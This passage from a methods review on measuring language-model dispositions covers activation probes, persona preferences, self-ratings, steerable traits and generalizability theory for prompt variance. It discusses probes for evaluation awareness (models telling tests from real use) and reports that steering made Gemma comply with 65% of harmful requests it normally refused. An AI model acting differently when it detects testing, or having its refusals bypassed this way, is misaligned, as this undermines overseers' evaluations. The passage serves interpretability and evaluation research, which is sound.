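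The success of the paired probe is less convincing. An isolated line of dialogue contains little sign of being a test, so a probe that labels every such line correctly has probably learned to recognise the dialogue collection. Devbunova tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four sets, where recognising the source is enough to label a prompt correctly. Both probes labelled all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Those prompts may look like real attempts at misuse, but the result gives no evidence that the paired probe learned to detect testing in general.

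The paired design is still useful for dispositions. A researcher could train a caution probe on both cautious and bold answers from questionnaires and from scenarios, so that the format does not predict the label. The researcher would then need to test the probe on a format not used in training, such as free writing.

### A direction that follows a model's choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on choices between tasks. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B were given two tasks at a time, in random order, and chose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, similar to the Bradley-Terry scores described earlier.

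The probe then predicted a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task, so it couldn't use the task's position in a pair. On held-out tasks, its predictions correlated .867 with the utilities for Gemma and .943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still .834 and .872.

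A probe could predict many of a model's choices from subject matter alone. If a model likes mathematics, for example, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices without detecting preference. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a separate text encoder's embeddings of the tasks. The probes on Gemma and Qwen did better than this baseline, especially on topics left out of training.

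An earlier account of the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, suggests that content still explains a good deal. On unseen topics, the correlation was .82 for Gemma, .63 for its base version without assistant training, and .35 for a small text encoder. According to the discussion under that account, a reader objected that this encoder was too weak, and the author then tried a much larger one, which came close to the base version. The assistant version may do better because its training added information about preferences, or because that training taught the model to gather information about the task at the end of the prompt, where the probe reads it.

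Changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks fixed gives a better test. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" and found that, for tasks on the named subject, changes in probe score correlated with changes in choice at about .95. The correlation was still at least .86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to disliking it. In 36 of 40 comparisons, Gemma's probe score differed most on the task matching that subject, out of 50 tasks.

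### Shared representations and different personas

The same probe can also predict the preferences of characters the model plays, though less accurately. Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default assistant with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys suffering. The evil character's utilities correlated −.15 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions correlated .24 with the evil character's choices, whereas the correlation should have been about −.15 if the probe had simply predicted what the assistant would choose.

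This is evidence of some shared representation, but a correlation of .24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities. The earlier account found −.16 for a probe applied to the same character, so the result also depends on details of the procedure. Probes trained on one persona and applied to another were also biased toward the training persona. Across 30 such combinations of non-assistant personas, predictions correlated .67 on average with the training persona's utilities, but only .43 with those of the persona the model was playing. A probe trained in one context can therefore misrepresent another even when it predicts better than chance.

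In a separate test, the researchers compared 500 harmful requests with harmless requests on the same topics. They supplied a reply that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. On average, harmful exchanges scored 4.52 points below harmless ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points above them for the evil persona. With the text encoder, harmful exchanges scored lower in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01 points. The clear reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the difference shrank under the evil persona but did not change sign.

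Steering showed that the direction can affect choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the range they tested, the share of choices going to the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. They chose the displayed range partly after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaged across the six personas, the same direction moved the share from about 5% to 95%.

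These experiments suggest that Gemma uses some of the same machinery to evaluate tasks in different situations, but its preferences still vary. The evil character and the assistant prefer different tasks, and a shared direction can reflect both sets of preferences because the persona changes the scores that tasks receive. To establish a stable liking for a subject, a researcher would have to show both that the same direction predicts the scores across situations and that the scores stay similar.

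The earlier account tested for a link between choices and ratings by steering Gemma while it rated single tasks. Its ratings rose from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", and the effect was clear in two of three response formats. Choices and ratings may therefore depend on some of the same information. A control question about something neutral, such as the length of a task, would show whether the steering simply raises ratings in general.

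The direction also separates true statements from false ones, with a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, so it is not specific to choosing tasks. Steering along it made Gemma comply with 65% of harmful requests that the model refused every time without steering. Preference, truth and willingness may share a broad representation of what is good or acceptable in the current role. A probe that responds to all three has weak discriminant validity as a measure of preference.

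Other results limit how far the finding generalises. In a small pilot with Qwen, steering moved choices by at most six percentage points at comparable strength, even though the probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. When the researchers trained a cruel character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, probes hardly transferred between that character and the assistant, with correlations of −.10 and .05. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe transferred to all the trained characters better than the similarity of their preferences would predict. Whether a representation is shared may depend on the model and the training as well as the character.

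### Self-ratings and activations in conversation

Self-descriptions mostly matched rated behaviour poorly, but behaviour depends on the task, so it might be a poor test of what a self-report measures. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared self-ratings with activations in the same conversation. Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so the answers couldn't affect later turns.

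For each concept, Martorell and Bianchi told the model to respond in two opposite ways, such as happily and sadly, and subtracted the mean activations of the replies. They also adjusted for how much each activation normally varied. They then checked the resulting probes in three ways:

- **Unseen texts.** The probes separated texts written to express opposite states by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations.
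- **Steering.** Another model compared replies steered in opposite directions and correctly picked the one that expressed the state more strongly in 63% to 97% of cases, with a median of 82%.
- **Instructions.** The researchers told the models to express one state or its opposite, then removed the instruction and scored the reply. The scores moved in the right direction for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly for 31.

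All three checks concern states expressed in text. They support using the probes to track how happy or interested a reply sounds, but they can't show that a model has a feeling apart from what it writes.

The self-ratings were only weakly related to these scores. Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while their probe scores fell. Within turns, the rating was significantly and positively related to the probe score of the preceding reply in only 13 of 32 combinations. In those 13, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings. When the researchers read the probe after the rating question, just before the model answered, the relation was significant in 19 combinations and the probe explained 13.6%.

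The difference arises partly because the question itself shifts the probe score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the score just as much, so a change of mood is an unlikely explanation. The probes were trained on full replies to neutral questions and may respond differently when the model is about to output a single digit, much as the standard probe for tests responded to layout.

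The later reading could also pick up the number the model is about to give, because the model calculates that number from the same activations. But this reading matched the affective ratings much less closely after the question about length. Steering gives stronger evidence that the ratings use the probed information, because it moved them in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations, by about one to two points on average. Martorell and Bianchi tested random directions only in the two smallest Llama models, where four of the eight probe effects were larger than that of every random direction.

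The ratings also tracked states they were not supposed to measure. Of the four probes, a rating was most strongly related to its own in only nine of 32 combinations, and chance would give eight. A more detailed comparison showed slightly more specificity than chance, but not enough to make the ratings good measures of separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of .77 with the interest probe and .10 with the wellbeing probe.

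When a model rated itself high, it also tended to rate the user high. The association between these ratings was .27 to .38, compared with .31 to .44 between its ratings of itself and of "the assistant" in the third person. Ratings of the four states also rose and fell together, although the probe scores for those states before the question did not. The ratings may partly reflect the general tone of the conversation, or a tendency to give higher numbers in some conversations than in others.

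Larger models gave more distinct ratings for themselves and the user, but their ratings didn't match the earlier probe scores any better. The tests covered models up to 27 billion parameters, one wording per concept and answers without reasoning, so they don't show how well current leading models would do. A developer using self-ratings should at least compare them with the model's internal state before the question and include a rating of something neutral.

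### Traits that models express, hide or resist

A model may be capable of tendencies it rarely shows. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked for such tendencies in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They computed difference-of-means directions for 53 traits, steered each model along them at increasing strengths, and had a model rate how strongly the replies expressed each trait from 0 to 100.

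A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points at full strength. A steerable trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. A trait was intractable if it started low and barely moved, or if the model would not write the examples needed to make a steering direction. The table gives the number of traits in each group.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
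|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients (17 traits) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General style and personality (19 traits) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Teaching young children (8 traits) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Carrying out tasks (9 traits) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss leave out one general trait, "evil", because the model refused to write examples of it. Both models were resourceful and goal-oriented by default, for instance, while hyperbole and sycophancy were steerable. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out behaviour that training has not made a default. This result is partly due to the scale, because a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only five points, however strongly the direction affects it. Steering against the trait would show whether it can change.

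The labels also depend more on ordinary behaviour than on activations. Zeng and colleagues could predict 92.5% of them for Qwen and 88.5% for gpt-oss from the unsteered replies and refusals alone. The judge was gpt-oss, which might favour its own style. The study also had no random directions for comparison, so a large rise under steering could come partly from a general disturbance that makes replies more exaggerated.

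The missing evil trait in gpt-oss shows that a trait can seem absent from a model when the method has failed to find it. A modified version of gpt-oss with weaker safety training would write evil replies, so the researchers computed a direction from its activations and added it to the original model. The average evil score rose as high as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, which means that many replies scored near one end of the scale or the other. Some refusals also reappeared in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

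This shows that the original model can produce such replies under intervention, not that it is disposed to produce them in normal use. Directions also interact. In 40 of 171 pairs of general traits, steering Qwen towards both traits at once made each much weaker than steering towards it alone. Scoring each trait separately would not reveal this interaction.

### Relations between traits inside a model

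A set of directions could also capture the correlations between traits found in people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) tested this with 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires. The questionnaires had 16 subscales, such as loneliness, life satisfaction and extraversion. Fourteen versions of Llama and Qwen models received one student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the other six. The study concerns what models infer about people rather than the models' own dispositions, but it shows that different ways of reading the same activations can give conflicting results.

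Larger models reproduced the relations between subscales more closely but also exaggerated them. Hsu and colleagues measured this by regressing the correlations in the models' answers on those in the students' answers. A slope of 1.5 means, roughly, that a correlation of .20 among students becomes .30 in the model's answers. The slopes ranged from about 0.5 in small models to 1.53 in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct.

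The researchers then looked for the same relations in the activations, using two methods. First, they trained probes to predict students' answers from the activations just before the model responded. Second, they computed a direction for each subscale by subtracting activations for low questionnaire scores from those for high ones. If loneliness and life satisfaction are negatively related in people, for example, their directions should be roughly opposite. The last two columns below show the correlation between the pattern from each method and the human pattern.

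| Model | Slope in model answers | Human pattern and probes | Human pattern and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.00 | .82 | −.06 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 1.35 | .83 | .37 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 1.28 | .82 | .13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruct | 1.53 | .84 | .66 |

Base and instruct models look almost the same when measured with the probes, but only the instruct models resemble people when measured with the directions. One likely reason is that the probes were trained on the students' answers, so some of the human pattern could come from the labels, while the directions had no such training. The labels can't account for everything, though, because shuffling activations between students cut the probe's slope in Llama 8B Instruct from 1.70 to 0.25.

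The probes also exaggerated the relations in every model they covered, with slopes from 1.38 to 1.77. To see whether the method caused this, Hsu and colleagues created artificial activations with known relations and added noise. The same kind of probe recovered a slope of about 1.05 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot. After they subtracted an estimate of this inflation, the remaining excess ranged from −0.09 to 0.66, so some models may not have exaggerated the relations internally. The estimate is rough because it takes the amount of noise from the directions, not the probes.

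Across all 14 models, those with more human-like directions also tended to exaggerate more in their answers (correlation .68). But the Qwen base model exaggerated the relations too, even though its directions hardly resembled the human pattern. Steering Llama 8B Instruct with one set of directions produced effects that partly followed the human pattern (.28), but the effects of another set did not reliably follow it (.14). The correlation across models therefore doesn't establish that models use these directions to predict the students' answers.

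## Separating the model's contribution from the prompt's

A model's score depends partly on the prompt, the test items and how researchers process the results. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much each of these contributes. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for testing people, and researchers now also apply it to language models.

### Splitting a score into parts

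Suppose each of several models answers the same items under each of several prompts. Every score is then a sum:

score = overall average + model + prompt + item + model-by-prompt + model-by-item + prompt-by-item + residual

The model part is how far a model's average over all prompts and items is from the overall average. The prompt part is a shift that affects every model equally. If a new wording raises one model's caution score by ten points and lowers another's by ten, that difference is part of the model-by-prompt part. The residual contains random noise and anything specific to one combination of model, prompt and item.

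The variance of each part shows how much it matters. A shift common to all models can't change their order, so only the parts that involve the model affect a ranking. With k prompts and n items,

coefficient = model variance / (model variance + model-by-prompt variance/k + model-by-item variance/n + residual variance/(k × n))

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, like a reliability coefficient. In a made-up example, the variances are 1 for the model, 4 for model-by-prompt, 0.3 for model-by-item and 2 for the residual. With one prompt and 100 items, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 4 + 0.003 + 0.02), or about 0.20.

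| Prompts | Items | Answers per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.78 |

Using ten times as many items makes no visible difference to the coefficient, while spreading the original 100 answers over 20 prompts nearly quadruples it. This is because every item under one prompt carries the same model-by-prompt shift. Suppose two models would score 50 and 60 on caution, averaged over all reasonable prompts, but the chosen prompt adds 15 points to the first and takes 5 from the second. Adding items will then give more precise estimates of 65 and 55, which rank the models in the wrong order. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same effect in simulations, where confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt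 and judge missed the true value more often as the number of items grew.

Models' levels are harder to measure than their order, because a shift that affects every model equally also counts as error. The coefficient for level adds three terms to the denominator: the prompt variance divided by the number of prompts, the item variance divided by the number of items, and the prompt-by-item variance divided by the product of the two numbers. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives an example in which people write essays on three topics and two raters mark each essay. The coefficient is .74 for ranking the writers and .68 for their level.

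If the researcher cares only about those three topics, the topics no longer count as a sample from a larger set. The coefficients rise to .88 and .86 on the same data, but they now describe how well people write on those topics rather than in general. A company that always uses one system prompt can reasonably treat it as fixed in this way, but a researcher who wants to call a model cautious across prompts can't.

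Repeating a prompt doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of model or wording. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates three language models rating 120 texts by language learners, using four wordings of the instructions. The ratings are used to compare the texts, not the models. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree at .91 to .94, but the coefficient for a single rating is only .74 when variation across models and wordings is included. Five runs raise it to .78, whereas four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to .88. Kishore chose the variances, so these numbers illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence of how real models behave.

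### When the framing decides the result

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied the theory to activation probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually build a probe's direction from two sets of prompts, one announcing a test and the other announcing ordinary use. But they can word these prompts in many ways, and two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the resulting scores rise or fall with model size.

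Noël wrote six framings that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was byte-identical across framings, so any difference between the pairs' directions had to come from the framing. Noël then measured how well each direction separated test questions from real user requests in a set of 400 prompts, using whichever layer did best. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 0.5 means perfect separation.

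The table shows three of the pairs for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
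| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness appears to grow with model size under the first framing but to shrink under the last. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

A correlation over four models can easily arise by chance, so Noël split the 400 prompts in half and recalculated the trend with size for each pair. The trends in the two halves correlated at .78, or .87 after correction for the smaller samples. This suggests the trends would mostly recur with other test prompts, but doesn't show that they would with other models. Noël also notes that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs. That is weak evidence that framing caused the disagreement, because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and the two studies tested different models.

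The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions that Noël built from the same pair with different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. This pattern held across ten models from four families. Checking a direction only by rebuilding it with new task texts would therefore miss its dependence on the framing and make it look almost perfectly reliable.

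In the main analysis, differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The coefficient for ranking the models with one framing pair and one sample of items was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because the model-by-framing variance was 13.4 times the model-by-item variance. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54 with the study's item sample. This is still below the conventional threshold of 0.80 because the number of items limits the coefficient once a study averages over enough framings.

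The largest component of the variance, 27.5%, came from choices that published descriptions leave out. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with one published description. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, and how the file marks the end of a line. At one point in the project, the line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

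The exact percentages may not hold for activation probes in general. Four models from one family give only a very rough estimate of how much models differ, and if these four are about equally aware of being tested, the model's share will be small however good the method is. The share also depends on which models are in the panel. In one check, adding a family of very small models raised the coefficient for comparing families from almost zero to 0.64, mainly because that family differed from the others in size.

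Noël repeated the analysis on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, a family from another developer. The model's share of the variance rose to 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, though within each family the correlation with size was still positive in some cases and negative in others. So the model accounts for a small part of the variance in all three families, but the exact amount is uncertain.

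Noël also made the framings in the 36 pairs differ on purpose, and a private chat and an automated agent are arguably different situations rather than two wordings of one. Close paraphrases would probably have produced less variance. The variance analysis covers only evaluation awareness, although Noël ran a few other checks on refusal.

The score may not measure awareness very well. A simple classifier that used only the words in the 400 prompts separated the two groups almost perfectly, which is the same kind of confound that Devbunova found with layout. When Noël rebuilt one earlier study's directions with randomly shuffled labels, the new directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

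### Where the variance lies in other measurements

The prompt is not always the main source of error in a model's score. Messing studied the sources of error in average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between the questions accounted for about 80% of the error, and everything involving the prompt's wording accounted for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore add more questions first.

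In a safety benchmark where three language models judged 141 replies, 43.8% of the variance came from differences between judges and another 16.7% from their disagreement over particular replies. Rewording the judges' instructions had almost no overall effect, but the effect varied by judge, which accounted for 12.4% of the variance.

Questions about dispositions are probably more sensitive to wording than questions with a correct answer, since the answer format mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. But this is a guess for any particular measure. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors a researcher might vary, to find out which ones account for the variance before committing resources to the main study.

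The model part also isn't always just the disposition, since it includes any response bias that raises a model's scores on every item. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) therefore treat a model's overall offset as bias and look for its individuality in the model-by-item part. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or morally good something is, giving 74.9 million ratings.

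Agreement among the models about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and model-by-word differences for 16.9%. The second figure ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for the gender a word suggests. These differences were also coherent across scales, since a model's departures on 13 of the scales predicted its departures on the remaining one 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' departures did. However, the study repeated one prompt per scale without rewording it, so some of these differences may be specific to the combination of model and prompt.

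The same component can thus be error in one study and the main result in another. If a model is unusually cautious about medicines, this adds error to a ranking of models by overall caution, but it is what a researcher building a profile of the model wants to find. That researcher should test the result with new wordings.

### Designing a comparison of probe types

A study that tests whether two types of behavioural probe bring out the same tendency has to vary content (what the prompt asks about) separately from format (how the model has to answer). Huang and colleagues did this with moral judgments by asking about the same stories in every format. If they had used different stories for the free sentences and the lettered answers, a low correlation could have come from either the stories or the format.

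Each type of probe also needs several wordings, and the researcher must decide in advance what counts as a rewording. Messing requires all versions to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. Kishore adds that a paraphrase introducing a new criterion is a different instrument, while near-identical paraphrases hide the variance the study is meant to measure.

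Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings that two experts have agreed are equivalent before data collection. With fewer, estimates of the variance between wordings are very imprecise. In the simulated example, four wordings gave an estimate of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

Genre and length should match unless they are what the study is about. Longer replies have room for more themes, and scorers may reward length for its own sake. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings, so that replies one standard deviation longer scored 0.23 points higher relative to human ratings. The simulated ratings were still highly reliable and agreed closely with the human ones, so the bias showed up only when Kishore compared the errors with reply length.

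If one of the formats is a questionnaire or a choice, half the items should be reversed, and each option should appear equally often in each position. Huang and colleagues found that models favoured the second option listed by about 5 percentage points on average, and the option that repeated the word used in the question by about 8. Swapping the order removes only the first bias, so the question also has to be asked with the opposite word.

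The answer scales should also match. Contreras gave the new questionnaire the same five-point scale as the Big Five inventory so that the scale could not explain any difference between their results. The scale had a labelled midpoint for items on which a model has no consistent tendency. Closed formats should offer a neutral answer because free writing always allows one.

The same scorer should then read every reply, and if there are two scorers, both should. If one model scored the essays and another scored the questionnaire comments, differences between the two models would look like an effect of format. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same set of texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts.

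The study should also report level, ordering and profile separately. Huang and colleagues, for example, report both a correlation and an average difference. When the same model judged the stories in two languages, its scores correlated .88 on average, but its score for a given story changed by an average of 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Free writing and direct questions about values

In Tenner and Tenner's comparison, the invitation to write freely and the questions about values differed in both content and format, so either difference could explain the low similarity in themes. Adding two prompts for the missing combinations of content and format would help separate their effects.

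| | Open subject | The model's values |
|---|---|---|
| **Invitation to write** | Write about 150 words on any subject you like. | Write about 150 words on what matters most to you. |
| **Direct question** | If you could discuss any subject, what would you say about it? Answer in about 150 words. | What matters most to you? Answer in about 150 words. |

The two prompts in each column differ only in format, and the two in each row differ only in content. The original comparison runs diagonally, from the top left to the bottom right, so it changes both.

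Suppose 20 models each answer four prompts in six wordings, 20 times per wording, giving 480 replies per model and 9,600 in all. The researcher labels the themes in the replies and calculates the average cosine similarity within each model. These invented results show two possible outcomes.

| Comparison | What changes | If format matters more | If content matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of wordings for one prompt | Wording | 0.80 | 0.80 |
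| Writing about values and answering about values | Format | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Writing on an open subject and writing about values | Content | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Writing on an open subject and answering about values | Both | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The diagonal comparison in the last row is 0.15 under either explanation. Only the two rows above it can distinguish the explanations, and the first row gives the noise ceiling for judging those two rows.

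The design also tests each contrast twice. For example, the researcher can measure the effect of format once with values as the subject and once with an open subject. If a direct question changes what models write about values but not what they write on an open subject, the researcher should keep the two results separate, because an average would be inaccurate for both subjects.

The prefix "Not as an assistant", which Tenner and Tenner used only with questions, should likewise appear with all four prompts, with none, or with half the replies to each prompt. The last option would also let the researcher measure the prefix's effect. Replies that say an AI has no values should get their own label. The researcher can then calculate the theme shares with and without them to see how much of the difference between formats comes from these disclaimers.

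Matching length and asking for prose in every format narrows the question, because people normally expect a free essay to be longer and more literary than an answer. If the themes are similar under the matched prompts but not under the original ones, length and genre probably explain the difference. A researcher interested in essays as models usually write them could run both versions. The actual lengths also need checking, since a model may ignore the limit in one format.

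If the theme of honesty appears in 10% of the pieces on an open subject and 60% of the answers about values, its frequency clearly depends on the prompt, but the models might still rank in the same order under both prompts. To compare profiles, the researcher can use each model's departures from the panel average, as described earlier.

Six wordings may not be enough to order the models reliably. If the model-by-wording variance were four times the model variance, as in the first example, six wordings would give a coefficient of at most 0.60, no matter how many replies the researcher collected for each wording. Reaching 0.80 would take at least 16 wordings. A pilot with a few models can give a rough estimate of the ratio between the two variances.

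If the researcher creates wordings by combining parts, such as four openings with four ways of naming the subject, the analysis has to track which parts each prompt uses. Prompts with the same opening may shift a model's themes in the same direction, so the 16 prompts are not independent. When Noël treated the 36 framing pairs as independent, the coefficient for the whole design was 0.63 instead of 0.26.

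Two formats are also too few to represent all the ways of eliciting themes. Comparing an invitation to write with a direct question can show how themes differ between those two formats, but not how much they would vary across stories, conversations and choices between topics. To support a claim that a model favours honesty whatever the format, a study would need to test several of those formats, each with its own set of wordings.
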